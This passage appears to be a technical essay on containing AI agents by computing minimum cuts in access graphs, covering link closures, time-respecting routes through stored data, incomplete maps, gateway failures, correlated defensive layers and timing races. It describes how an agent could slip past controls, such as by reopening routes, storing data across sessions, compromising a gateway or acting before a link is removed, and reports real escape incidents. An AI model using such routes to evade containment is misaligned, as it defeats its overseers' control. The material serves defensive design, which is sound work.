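The company can now compute a minimum cut on the closure instead of on the present graph, weighting each possible link by the cost of preventing it from ever appearing. The closure contains every link that could exist at any moment, so it contains every path the agent could ever use, and the cut includes at least one link from each path. The cut therefore holds against any sequence of permitted actions, as long as the removed links can't return. If a rule could recreate one of them, the company also has to block that use of the rule.

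Suppose the document store has an export feature that can copy files into a folder from which the build server runs scripts. The feature is off, but the agent could turn it on with a request through the gateway. This adds a possible link W→C to the example network. If the company makes the original minimum cut and ignores the feature, the agent can open the route A→G→W→C→D by changing one setting.

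If disabling the feature permanently costs 1, the minimum cut of the closure removes P→C, G→C, W→D and W→C, for a total of 8 instead of 7. If the company can't disable it because other teams depend on it, W→C gets a capacity too large to cut, and the minimum rises to 9. Two cuts then tie:

- Removing A→G and P→C leaves two nodes within the agent's reach and four that can reach the database, which makes 8 pairs where a new link would restore access.
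- Removing W→D and C→D leaves five nodes within the agent's reach and only the database on the other side, which makes 5 pairs.

The second cut is the better choice if the company worries about links that its rules don't describe. It also lets the agent keep using the gateway.

A cut of the closure can block more links than necessary. Before any cut, the agent can run a job on the build server, read the stored password and log in to the database directly, if the network allows the connection. The closure therefore contains A→D, and every cut of it must include that link. But once the company has removed P→C and G→C, the agent may have no way to get the password, so blocking A→D may be unnecessary.

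To check a cheaper plan, the company removes the links the plan would cut, runs the closure procedure on what is left, and looks for a path from the agent to the database. The plan works if there is no such path. The procedure has to start with every credential the agent already has, because closing the route to the build server doesn't erase a password the agent has copied.

Finding an optimal plan this way is harder than checking one. A possible link may need several existing links before it can appear, like a step with several conditions in an attack graph, so the hitting set problem arises again. The minimum cut of the closure is easier to compute and always safe, so it is a reasonable starting point for finding a better plan.

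### When the closure contains almost everything

An agent that can write programs, use any credential it finds and ask people for help might create nearly any link. The closure could then join almost every pair of nodes, which might make the calculation seem useless.

Suppose every missing link in the example network could appear, and preventing each one costs c. The original minimum cut then costs 7 + 5c, because the company also has to prevent links between five pairs of nodes that had none. The cut at the database costs 9 + 3c, and the cut at the agent costs 10 + 3c. No other cut is cheaper than all three. The original cut is therefore still the cheapest if c is less than 1, and the cut at the database is the cheapest if c is greater than 1.

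The company can therefore use even a full closure to find where to cut, but an engineer may have chosen the same place anyway. Blocking every possible link in a large network could also be impractical, so the closure is much more useful if it is small.

Restricting one tool may not reduce what an agent can do. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen and colleagues listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and checked which ones each agent could bring about. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool, but the agent can still run shell commands and start sub-agents that do the same, so it could bring about the same 537 outcomes as in ordinary mode. Gemini CLI, another coding agent, also removes shell access in its planning mode, where the number fell from 552 to 76.

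One general-purpose tool can therefore account for most of what an agent can do. The comparison counts outcomes instead of links, so it is only indirect evidence about the size of a closure. It also shows that an agent restricted to planning has to leave most of the work to someone else.

A less drastic approach lets the agent use its access freely but restricts what can extend it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent in which only one trusted rule can issue new authority. The other rules only use existing authority or pass part of it to a sub-agent. Planted text can change what the agent asks for, but it can't increase the total authority available for the task. In graph terms, the agent's own actions can't add a link that goes beyond what the trusted rule has issued.

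*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) allows more flexibility. The user sets a ceiling on the agent's permissions when first granting access. The agent's active permissions can rise and fall below the ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can raise it. Passing tests or having a good record isn't enough to raise it, partly because the agent may have produced that evidence itself. The company could compute the closure from the ceiling instead of from everything the agent might request. This works only if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and doesn't underestimate its effects.

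New resources need a separate check because their permissions may be unknown until they arrive. Zhu and Wang put each one in quarantine, where the agent can't use it, until a program has determined its actual permissions and checked the whole graph with the resource added. In one of their examples, the user allows an agent to spend 20 dollars on an isolated, read-only server, but the provider returns an administrator's credential with access to outside networks. The credential stays in quarantine even though the payment is valid.

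In a test of the rules, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang chose these cases themselves, so the test shows that the rules work as designed but not how they would handle an unfamiliar provider. Their method covers only resource types that someone has described in advance. This restriction is one way to avoid the general problem, which is undecidable.

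Bishop (1981), in *Hierarchical Take-Grant Protection Systems*, restricted the take and grant rules so that every graph stays secure and nobody has to analyse each one separately. A company can similarly have the gateway refuse all requests that change settings, issue credentials or register tools, which removes many possible links with one control.

The agent will still sometimes need new access, which a person must approve. In the example, an administrator might approve the export feature without noticing that the build server runs files from that folder, which would reopen the path to the database. The approval request should show whether the new link runs from a node the agent can reach to one that can reach the database. A program can check this with two searches of the graph, and the company can reserve human review for requests that would restore access.

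## Routes that exist only over time

The guarantee for a complete cut assumes that one snapshot of the network describes the whole period. Many links are open only part of the time, such as those used by a nightly backup or a morning report refresh. Suppose the company in the example has removed P→C and G→C, so the only remaining route to the database goes through the document store. The agent can call the gateway at any hour, but the gateway can write to the store (G→W) only at 9:00, and the store queries the database (W→D) only at 11:00. These two links are never open together, so no snapshot contains a path from the agent to the database. But a spreadsheet the agent writes at 9:00 is still in the store at 11:00, when the refresh runs the spreadsheet's query on the database.

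If W→D opens at 9:00 and G→W opens at 11:00, the route fails that day. If the same schedule repeats daily, the spreadsheet stays in the store overnight and its query runs at 9:00 the next day.

### Time-respecting paths

*Connectivity and Inference Problems for Temporal Networks* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Kumar, 2002) labels each link with the time at which it carries something, and calls a path time-respecting if the labels never decrease along it. Under the original schedule, the path A→G→W→D has the labels 9, 9 and 11, so it is time-respecting. If the two openings are swapped, the labels become 11, 11 and 9, and the path is no longer time-respecting.

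In the strict version of a route over time, each link must open in a later time step than the one before it. The looser version also allows consecutive links to open in the same step. According to *Menger Theorem for Temporal Paths (Not Walks)* (Ibiapina, Lopes and colleagues, 2022), the strict version suits short time steps and the looser one suits long steps. An agent can make many tool calls in an hour, so an hourly timetable needs the looser version.

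Some networks are designed to rely on such paths. *Delay-Tolerant Networking Architecture* (Cerf et al., 2007) describes a design in which nodes keep messages in persistent storage until they can forward them.

The simplest safe method is to combine every link that is ever open into one graph and compute an ordinary minimum cut. This cut blocks every time-respecting path, because each one is also a path in the combined graph. It may remove more than necessary, because some paths in the combined graph have their links in the wrong order. But if the schedule repeats indefinitely and every node keeps data until its next link opens, data can eventually travel along every path in the combined graph. The combined graph then gives the exact minimum cut for links that the company removes permanently.

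A more detailed model is useful if the period is short, if stores delete their data, or if the company can close a link at certain hours but can't remove it.

### Building the time-expanded graph

A time-expanded graph turns a timetable into an ordinary graph. Ibiapina and colleagues describe the construction, which for the example works as follows:

1. Divide the period into time steps, here 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00.
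2. Make a copy of every node for every step. The document store becomes W9, W10 and W11.
3. For each step at which a link is open, connect the copies for that step. This gives G9→W9 and W11→D11, along with a link from the agent to the gateway at each step.
4. Add a waiting link from each copy of a node to the next, such as W9→W10 and W10→W11. Its capacity is the cost of clearing the node's data between the two steps, or a number too large to cut if the company can't clear it.
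5. Merge all the copies of the agent into one node, and do the same for the database.

The hidden route now appears as an ordinary path, A→G9→W9→W10→W11→D, and any minimum-cut method can find what to remove. A network of 1,000 nodes with hourly steps for a week has about 168,000 node copies, which is still a practical size. If waiting is unlimited, the company can also leave out any step at which no link is open.

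### Closing a link for an hour or for good

Each removed link in this graph closes a connection at one time step only. Suppose G→W still opens only at 9:00, but the document store now queries the database at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00. Closing either link for one step costs 1, removing it for good costs its original weight, and the agent must keep its access to the gateway. The answer depends on what the company is choosing between:

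| Method | What it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate minimum cut for each snapshot | Nothing | 0 |
| A minimum cut of single time steps | G→W at 9:00 | 1 |
| A minimum cut of permanent removals | W→D | 2 |

Cutting each snapshot separately fails because no single snapshot contains a path. The other two methods protect the database, but they remove different links. Closing W→D for single steps would cost 3, because the company would have to block all three queries, while removing G→W permanently would cost 5.

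Choosing the best links one step at a time can also give poor results in network planning. Gerard, Fraire and Céspedes (2026), in *Contact Plan Design For Optical Interplanetary Communications*, scheduled laser links for sending data between planets. Planning for the whole period provided over 30% more capacity than a greedy algorithm that used the same network model.

A temporary closure also has to last long enough, because an agent whose request fails at 9:00 can repeat it at 10:00. In an example from *Survivability in Time-varying Networks* (2015), closing a single link for one time step can't separate two nodes, but closing the right link for two consecutive steps can.

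When a cut removes links at single time steps, the minimum cut is easy to compute and the max-flow min-cut theorem still applies. Berman proved this in *Vulnerability of scheduled networks and a generalization of Menger's theorem* (1996). In Berman's networks, each scheduled link has a start and a finish time, and a path can use a link only after the previous one has finished. The greatest number of such paths between two ends that share no scheduled link equals the smallest number of scheduled links whose removal separates those ends. Berman's algorithm also calculates how late information could arrive if any given number of scheduled links failed.

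A minimum cut is harder to find when removals are permanent, because each removal deletes a link's copies at every time step, just as revoking a credential removes several links at once. In *Snapshot disjointness in temporal graphs*, Ibiapina and Silva proved that finding the fewest links to remove permanently is NP-complete, even with two time steps.

The company can still find upper and lower bounds on the cost of the best permanent cut. The minimum cut of the combined graph always works, so its cost is an upper bound. For a lower bound, the company can reuse the method for shared controls, dividing each link's removal cost among its time steps. In the example, each of the three copies of W→D gets 2/3, and the single copy of G→W gets 5. Both bounds are 2, so removing W→D is optimal.

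### Removing machines

The same difficulty arises when the company takes machines offline. Kempe and colleagues showed that Menger's theorem, which equates the fewest machines to remove with the most paths that share no intermediate machine, fails in general for time-respecting paths. A separate network with three intermediate machines X, Y and Z is enough to show why. Each link opens once:

| Link | Open at |
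|---|---|
| A→X | 1:00 |
| X→Y | 2:00 |
| X→Z | 2:00 |
| Y→D | 3:00 |
| A→Y | 4:00 |
| Y→Z | 5:00 |
| Z→D | 6:00 |

The agent can't use A→Y→D, because Y→D has closed by the time A→Y opens. Every working route passes through at least two of the three machines, so any two routes share a machine. But removing one machine is never enough. Without X, the agent can use A→Y→Z→D. Without Y, it can use A→X→Z→D, and without Z, A→X→Y→D. So the company has to remove two machines, even though no two routes are separate. If the timetable repeated every day, the agent could use A→Y→D by waiting overnight at Y. That route shares no machine with A→X→Z→D, so the number of separate routes would again equal the number of machines to remove.

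Taking a machine offline for a single time step removes only one of its copies, so the ordinary theory applies. Ibiapina and colleagues proved that in this case, if routes may revisit a machine, the equality holds and a polynomial-time method finds the smallest set. The table shows which versions hold when a route can use several links within one time step.

| What the company removes | Does the equality hold? | Difficulty of finding the smallest set |
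|---|---|---|
| A link at one time step | Yes | Polynomial time |
| A machine at one time step | Yes, if routes may return to a machine | Polynomial time |
| A link for good | No | NP-complete from two time steps |
| A machine for good | No | NP-complete from two time steps |
| All links in the network at one time step | No | Probably takes much longer as the number of closed steps grows |

The last row describes a company that shuts down all connections at certain hours. Ibiapina and Silva point out that a program can try every combination if the number of closures is small. Choosing three hours out of 24 gives only 2,024 combinations.

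The results on permanently removing machines come from *The Complexity of Finding Small Separators in Temporal Graphs* (Zschoche, Fluschnik and colleagues, 2017). Under the strict definition, the problem is polynomial for up to four time steps and becomes NP-complete at five. Under the looser definition, it is manageable if only a few machines have links that change over time, as may be true in a company where most connections are permanent. *Temporal Graph Classes* (Fluschnik, Molter and colleagues, 2018) shows that the problem is also polynomial for networks whose structure is close to a tree. Zschoche and colleagues used two-way links, so their methods for the easier cases may not carry over to access graphs. The hardness results do carry over, because two opposite arrows can represent a two-way link.

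### When only fast routes count

Dondi and Lafond (2025), in *Novel Complexity Results for Temporal Separators with Deadlines*, count only routes that take at most ℓ time steps from their first link to their last. The deadline makes even the removal of links at single time steps hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always get arbitrarily close to the minimum. Their method stays within a factor of 2 log₂(2ℓ) of the minimum, which is about 11 for a deadline of 24 steps.

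*Testing Robustness of Temporal Transportation Networks via Interval Separators* (Dondi and Hosseinzadeh, 2026) also uses a deadline, but takes each machine offline for one continuous interval, like a maintenance window, and minimises the total time offline. The problem is NP-hard, so the paper uses integer programming, a general technique for optimising over whole-number choices. On transport networks with 50 time steps, the best plans usually closed a few nodes for short periods. Running time depended more on the number of routes that met the deadline than on the size of the network. The timetables were partly random, so results might differ for a company's schedule.

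A deadline is usually the wrong assumption for an AI agent, because the spreadsheet in the document store can run its query long after the agent's session has ended. A deadline makes sense only if the route carries something that soon becomes useless, such as a login code that expires after a few minutes. Without a deadline, the company can use the easier calculation for single time steps.

### Stored data as a route

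Any place where the agent can leave data, such as a shared file, message queue, cache or its own memory, acts as a waiting link if something can read the data later. Suppose an agent can read customer records only in the morning and has internet access only in the afternoon. The permissions never overlap, but if the agent keeps notes between sessions, it can send out in the afternoon what it read in the morning. This calculation must keep the agent's copies separate and represent its memory as waiting links between them.

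Erasing the agent's memory at noon removes one of these waiting links. The agent could still save the records in the document store before noon and read them back afterwards, so the company has to clear every store the agent can write to and read from, or block the reads. A model that excludes routes that return to a node would leave out this route, because it starts at the agent's morning session and returns to the agent.

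The model therefore needs to include how long each store keeps its data. If the document store deletes files after one hour, a spreadsheet written at 9:00 is gone before the query at 11:00. The waiting links in the basic construction can't represent this limit, because a file could follow one after another indefinitely. The company can represent it by drawing a node for each opening of a link instead of for each machine. The node "G→W at 9:00" then leads to "W→D at 11:00" only if the store keeps files for at least two hours. Closing a link at one time step now means removing a node, and node splitting turns the problem of choosing which nodes to remove into an ordinary minimum cut.

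This graph also shows when the agent can get around a deletion rule. If G→W opens again at 10:00, the agent can save the file a second time, and the new copy lasts until 11:00. The retention time in the model should be the longest that any usable copy survives, including backups.

*The Complexity of Finding Temporal Separators under Waiting Time Constraints* (Molter, 2021) studies paths that can wait only a limited time at each node. It models infections that leave people immune, so a path can't return to anyone it has already passed through. Under that rule, even checking whether removing a given set of nodes blocks every path is hard. Data can return to a machine, and when paths may return, the check can be done in polynomial time. Finding the fewest machines to remove permanently is still NP-hard.

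Storage, as well as timing, can limit how much data gets out. *Temporal flows in Temporal networks* (Akrida, Czyzowicz and colleagues, 2016) gives a method for calculating how much can get through a network whose links open only on certain days, including when each node has limited storage. Suppose the database can export 50 gigabytes to the document store at 9:00, and the gateway can read 30 gigabytes from it at 11:00. If the store holds at most 10 gigabytes, only 10 can get out by this route. Like a rate limit, a storage limit does not protect something as small as a password.

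Stored data also affects a cut made after the agent has started work. The proof that a complete cut works assumes the agent has no influence on the resource's side at the start. Suppose the agent uploads a package at 9:00, the build server installs it, and the company makes the original minimum cut at 10:00. That cut leaves C→D open, so the package's code can still log in to the database at 11:00. The company also has to remove the package from the build server or rebuild the server from a clean copy. A cut next to the database, removing W→D and C→D, would have kept the code out without any cleaning, provided the code had not already reached the database.

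## Links missing from the map and gateways that fail

A complete cut protects the database only if the company's map contains every link the agent could use and every control and machine works as mapped. Suppose the engineer who drew the example network didn't know that the document store runs queries on the database, and so left out W→D. The minimum cut on that map removes P→C and G→C for a total of 5. The calculation is correct for the map, but the agent can still reach the database through the document store.

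Including a link that doesn't exist does much less harm than leaving out one that does. If the map wrongly included a link P→D with a weight of 2, the minimum cut would remove A→P, G→C and W→D for a total of 8. The company would spend 1 more than necessary, but the database would be safe. An engineer who isn't sure whether a link exists should therefore include it.

### Sources for the map

A company can draw its map from configuration, recorded traffic or documentation, and each of these leaves out different links.

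Configuration, such as firewall rules and lists of permissions, shows which connections the company allows, including those nobody has used. It doesn't show what a machine does with the data it receives, such as whether the build server runs code from the packages it fetches. A running system can also differ from its configuration files, for instance after someone makes an emergency change by hand.

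Recorded traffic shows which connections were used, including undocumented ones, but it misses links that haven't been used yet and often misses rarely used ones. If a job runs once every 30 days, a week of recording has a 23% chance of capturing it.

Documentation explains what each connection is for and may be the only source of information about services that other companies run, but it goes out of date. Anthropic points out that a company can read the code of a locally installed tool and lock its version, while the operator of a hosted tool can change the tool's behaviour at any time after the company approves it.

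The safest map includes every link that appears in any of the three. Traffic that no rule permits suggests that a control isn't working, while a rule that no traffic has ever used may point to a link the company can remove with little disruption. In CISA's microsegmentation guide, this mapping is a separate phase of planning. An organisation first chooses the resources to protect, then identifies what depends on them, and then writes the rules. It can start with a few resources, so it doesn't need to map the whole network first.

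### Traffic that a control doesn't cover

A common way to miss a link is to assume a control covers all of an agent's traffic. For example, the firewall for GitHub's Copilot coding agent limits which internet addresses the agent can contact, but according to GitHub's 2025 documentation, it applies only to programs the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers, which give the agent additional tools, or programs that run in the setup steps. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall.

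This firewall's allowlist does not cover links that start at an MCP server, so the access graph needs a separate node for each server, with its own links to the outside. If the agent can edit the file that lists the setup steps, and its edits take effect in a later session, the graph should also include the setup programs.

Claude Cowork has a similar gap, which Anthropic created deliberately. The code the agent writes runs in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. MCP servers installed on the user's computer used to run there too, but they were hard to audit, they broke when the VM changed, and some had to work with programs outside it. So Anthropic moved them out of the VM and let administrators decide which ones to allow. The VM's controls still cover the agent's code but not these servers.

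Drawing an approved internet domain as a single node can also hide a link. After an agent uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry grants the use of every function at that domain. On the map, the domain should have one node for the user's account and another for all other accounts. Anthropic removed the link to the second node with a new proxy inside the VM that only lets through requests carrying the VM's own session token. The proxy has to be inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Claude Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

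### Measuring segmentation with a sample

A large company can't check every pair of machines, so it may want an estimate of how well it has divided its network. Official guidance doesn't include a numerical measure. CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, for example, has four stages, and an organisation assesses for itself which one it has reached.

*How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) proposes a measure called segmentedness, the share of pairs of machines that the company's rules forbid to communicate directly. A network of n machines has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Segmentedness is 0 if every machine may contact every other, and 1 if none may. In a network of 100 machines with a segmentedness of 0.9, a machine may contact about ten others on average.

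To estimate the measure, the company picks pairs at random and tests whether they can connect. If it tests M pairs and a share p of them can't connect, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/M)

The margin is widest when p is 1/2, where it equals 0.98/√M. For a margin of 0.1, M must be at least 96.04, so 97 pairs are enough. This holds for a network of any size because the formula doesn't include the number of machines.

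The estimate can help a company track its progress or compare two divisions, but it can't show whether an agent can reach a particular resource. Dube acknowledges that the measure ignores movement through several machines and assumes that the rules work. In the example network, 7 of the 15 pairs have a link, so the segmentedness is 8/15, or 53%. The minimum cut removes three links and raises it to 73%. Removing A→P, P→C and G→W also raises it to 73%, but those links have a total weight of 12 instead of 7, and the route A→G→C→D stays open. In a network of 100 machines, removing three links would change the measure by less than a tenth of a percentage point, far below the margin of error.

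A sample is also unlikely to find a single stray link missing from the map. An access graph with 100 nodes has 9,900 possible links, because each of its 4,950 pairs can be linked in either direction. A random sample of 97 ordered pairs has about a 1% chance of including the stray link, or about 2% if connections are two-way, as Dube treats them. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the company would have to test 95% of the possible links. If none of the 97 tests finds a stray link, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of the possible links are stray, or about 300 links.

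The company can do much better with about the same effort by choosing which connections to test. Every route to the database ends with a link into it, so in a network of 100 machines, the company can try to connect to the database from each of the other 99. This takes only two more tests than the random sample and finds every machine that can connect directly at that time. The company also has to list everything the database downloads, such as software updates, because influence can arrive over connections that the database opens. A cut further from the database needs more tests, because a stray link could bypass it between more pairs of machines.

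### Counting unknown flaws

Even a complete map can be wrong about which connections a machine will accept. Software often has unreported flaws, known as zero-day vulnerabilities, and an intruder who finds one can make a machine accept a connection it should refuse. The company can't put these flaws on the map because it doesn't know about them.

*k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia, Singhal and Noel, 2010) counts how many unknown flaws an intruder would need, so it doesn't have to predict what they are. It assumes that every service the intruder can contact might have one. The measure, k, is the smallest number of different unknown flaws that would let the intruder reach a given resource. A higher k is safer because one intruder is less likely to have several unknown flaws that all work on the same network at the same time.

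Suppose the company makes the minimum cut in the example network with a firewall that blocks all connections from the agent's side to the build server and the database. To reach the build server, the agent would need one flaw in the firewall and another in the server's login service. From there it could use the existing link to the database, so k is 2 for this route. If the firewall and the login service both rely on the same encryption library, one flaw in the library might defeat both, and k would fall to 1.

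A flaw in a product counts only once, however many machines run it, so a longer route can be weaker than a shorter one. Getting through two firewalls of different makes takes two flaws, but getting through three of the same make takes only one, and adding a fourth of that make wouldn't raise the number.

Shared flaws also make k hard to compute. Finding k is NP-hard, like the minimum label cut, although it would be a shortest-path problem if every step needed a different flaw. Checking that k is at least some small number is still manageable. To check that k is at least 3, a program can assume flaws in two products at a time, add the links that those flaws would open, and search for a path to the resource. If the network uses 50 products, there are only 1,225 pairs to try.

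If the map omits a direct link to the database, the true k is zero, whatever value was calculated. The measure also treats every flaw as equally hard to find, although a widely reviewed firewall is probably harder to break than a program the company wrote last month. A given k also provides less protection as AI models get better at finding flaws, and a k of 1 provides little against a model with critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet OpenAI's threshold for that capability.

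### Sending everything through one gateway

A company can build its network so that the agent has only one way out, rather than search a complicated network for a cut. This design follows the principle of complete mediation, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The principle requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. They explicitly included access while the system starts up, recovers from a failure, shuts down or undergoes maintenance.

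An agent's startup is easy to overlook. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there, but it used to read the folder's settings before asking. Those settings could make it run a program, so anyone who could write to the folder could get a program run before the user had agreed. Anthropic fixed this by delaying everything that depends on the folder's contents until the user agrees.

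Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions can change after the check. If the company forbids the build server to log in to the database but leaves existing sessions open, C→D remains usable until the last session ends.

Zero trust applies much the same idea to whole networks. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard description, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as SP 800-207, says that a machine should not be trusted just because it is inside the company's network. A policy engine decides whether to grant each request, and an enforcement point on the path between the user and the resource opens or refuses the connection. Each grant lasts for one session. Microsegmentation, as CISA describes it, puts these enforcement points close to small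 groups of resources, so a company can have many small gateways instead of one large one.

Tran and colleagues argue that the network should enforce the rules for agents. They draw on Ethane, an earlier design for company networks built around the argument that a policy works only if all traffic passes the point that enforces it. They also consider the end-to-end argument, a principle of internet design that favours leaving a function to the machines at either end of a connection if they can perform it completely. An agent that an attacker can manipulate can't reliably block its own leaks, so they conclude that this function belongs outside the agent. In their design, every agent has its own small gateway, called a sidecar, which can allow a request, refuse it, remove sensitive details or ask the user. The rules come from a separate system that the agent can't reach.

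In the example network, the company could close A→P and have the gateway fetch packages for the agent. A→G would then be the agent's only link. To confirm this, the company would only have to check A's links, which is much easier than mapping the whole network.

But the company still needs the rest of the map to decide which requests the gateway should allow. If the gateway lets the agent write spreadsheets, the route A→G→W→D stays open even though every request from the agent passes through the gateway. The gateway permits the write to the document store, and the database accepts the spreadsheet's query because it comes from the document store, a trusted source. To close the route, the company has to either block spreadsheets that contain queries at the gateway or remove W→D.

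The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) draws a related distinction between a sandbox, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and the agent's authority, which determines what it may do there. In CoSAI's example, an agent had permission to call a gym's booking service, with no limit on whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a particular person, resource and condition, and requiring that authority never grow as one service passes a request to another. If the document store had to pass along the agent's identity with each query, the database could refuse queries that the agent started.

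Because fixed rules about connections can't stop an agent from oversharing with an approved service, Tran and colleagues propose additional checks on the data's sender, recipient and sensitivity, and on the task. A medical detail might be appropriate for a health application but not for a restaurant booking. The sidecar can enforce some of these checks as fixed rules, but others require a language model to judge the context, and it can be wrong. A link protected only by a model's judgement therefore still counts as open when computing a minimum cut.

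### When the gateway itself fails

The main objection to a single gateway is that it is a program, and programs have flaws. Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that in 2026 OpenAI agents reached the internet through the package proxy that was their only permitted exit. A single gateway makes all of an agent's traffic easy to check, but one failure in it can open every route at once.

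The damage from a gateway failure depends on what the gateway can reach. If it can connect to every machine in the company, an agent that takes it over can reach them all and gets any credentials stored on the gateway. A separate firewall that lets the gateway contact only the services it needs would limit the damage.

The strength of a cut also depends on where the company blocks each link. In the example's original minimum cut, two of the three controls are on the gateway and the document store, which the agent can still reach after the cut. If a flaw let the agent take over the gateway, the agent could turn the tool that starts build jobs back on and restore G→C. The cut would be stronger if the build server refused requests from the gateway and the database refused requests from the document store. The links and weights would stay the same, but the agent would have to defeat a machine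 on the resource's side of the cut.

A shared gateway can also connect agents that are supposed to be separate. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green argues that agents in separate sandboxes could influence one another through a shared package cache. Green expects email and shared documents to play the same role for agents that different people deploy independently. On the map, any store that one agent can write to and another can read gives the first a path to the second. Sandboxing each agent doesn't remove these paths if the agents share services outside their sandboxes.

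OpenAI responded by replacing the live internet in its training environment with a stored copy of the web, which its most advanced models now use (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). In graph terms, OpenAI replaced a filtered link to the internet with a link to a store that has no onward link. A flaw in the store's software would do less harm than one in a proxy, because the store doesn't need an internet connection to work.

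According to Kitson, OpenAI considers complete isolation infeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, which have to stay on the map. Working offline is also much less practical in deployment than in training. A model can learn to use the web from a stored copy, but an agent that books flights needs the airline's real website.

OpenAI explained in August 2026 that its controls for riskier work are also meant to prevent a single compromised task or supporting service from opening access to the internet or another internal network. This amounts to requiring a k of at least 2, provided that the same flaw can't defeat both barriers. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of permanent permissions. It said the cost and the delays to its research were great. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training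 environment*, from October 2026, adds that the company used its strongest models to test the new boundaries.

A company that relies on such boundaries should be able to explain why it trusts them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. For an access graph, this documentation could list the evidence for each assumption behind the cut, such as the date of the last connection test and the location of each control.

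Anthropic drew a different lesson from its products, in which widely used components, such as the software that runs VMs, held up but its own allowlist proxy failed. It therefore advises caution with custom components, because attackers have tested the standard ones for much longer. It also tries to keep anything worth stealing out of the agent's reach. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and the VM gets only a limited token that the company can revoke separately.

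In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) endorses a security researcher's conclusion that an off-the-shelf VM can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because a VM has too many features that could have flaws. OpenAI's tests support this view. Kitson reports that the tests led OpenAI to contribute security fixes to several open-source projects, including gVisor, an isolation program that Anthropic also uses. Anthropic's advice is still reasonable for choosing between a standard component and a new one, but a standard component may not be strong enough to be the only barrier.

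### Layers that fail together

People usually compensate for an unreliable control by adding more. If three controls each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that a shared flaw, such as a bug in an operating system that all three layers run on, defeats all of them 2% of the time. For each layer still to fail 10% of the time overall, it must fail about 8.16% of the time when the shared flaw is absent. The chance that all three fail is then

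0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205

or about 2.1%, which is more than 20 times as high as with independent layers. Almost all of it comes from the shared flaw, so another layer on the same operating system would achieve very little.

| Layers | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers that share the flaw | 2.1% |
| Four layers that share the flaw | 2.0% |
| Two layers that share the flaw and one independent layer | 0.27% |

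Moving one of the three layers to a different operating system reduces the risk by a factor of almost eight, while adding a fourth layer that runs the same operating system as the others barely changes it. The disjoint cuts described earlier share no links, but a single flaw can still defeat them all if they are enforced by the same brand of firewall.

Claude Cowork's VM has six main isolation mechanisms, but the operating system inside the VM enforces four of them. According to Anthropic, only the other two would still work if the agent gained full control of that operating system. Anthropic therefore kept the inner four simple and relies mainly on the outer two, so counting six layers would greatly overstate the protection.

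Different kinds of defensive layers are less likely to share a flaw. A bug in a firewall, for example, wouldn't normally disable a monitor that reads what the agent is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when employees use a model, and protections against misuse after release. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

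Human approval is also a different kind of layer, but consent fatigue weakens it. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. An automatic system that now handles many of these decisions misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Either layer can also weaken the sandbox. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it, and a careless approval or a persuasive planted instruction can lead it to make an exception. Claude Cowork's first design had no component that could grant such exceptions.

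Adding one layer can also weaken another. The VM that isolated Claude Cowork also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Anthropic lets administrators collect the agent's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Adding a VM may therefore reduce the combined risk by less than the calculation for independent layers suggests.

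These percentages can also understate the risk if they describe single attempts. If three layers failed together by chance in 0.1% of attempts, an agent that made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A software flaw is worse, because once the agent finds it, the same method will usually work every time until someone fixes the flaw. For an agent that keeps trying, the company should therefore estimate the chance that each layer has a flaw the agent could find before anyone stops it.

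## Recomputing the cut while agents run

A company can recompute its cut as links appear and disappear. However, a new link stays open until a program detects and removes it, and the agent may use it before then.

### How often the agent gets there first

Suppose a program recomputes the cut every 60 seconds, removing a link takes another 5 seconds, and the agent needs 20 seconds to find and use a new link. A link that appears just before a calculation stays open for about 5 seconds, and one that appears just after it stays open for about 65. If links appear at random moments, their lifetimes spread evenly over this range, and the agent can use every link that lasts longer than 20 seconds. The share it can use in time is

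(5 + 60 − 20)/60 = 75%

An agent that gets two such links has a 94% chance of being able to use at least one. Other values give very different results:

| Time between calculations | Removal time | Time the agent needs | Links the agent can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 5 s | 20 s | 75% |
| 30 s | 5 s | 20 s | 50% |
| 15 s | 5 s | 20 s | 0% |
| 60 s | 5 s | 10 s | 92% |
| 1 s | 5 s | 3 s | 100% |

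Recomputing the cut every 15 seconds is enough to stop the agent that needs 20 seconds. No schedule helps against an agent that needs only 3 seconds, because removing the link takes longer than that.

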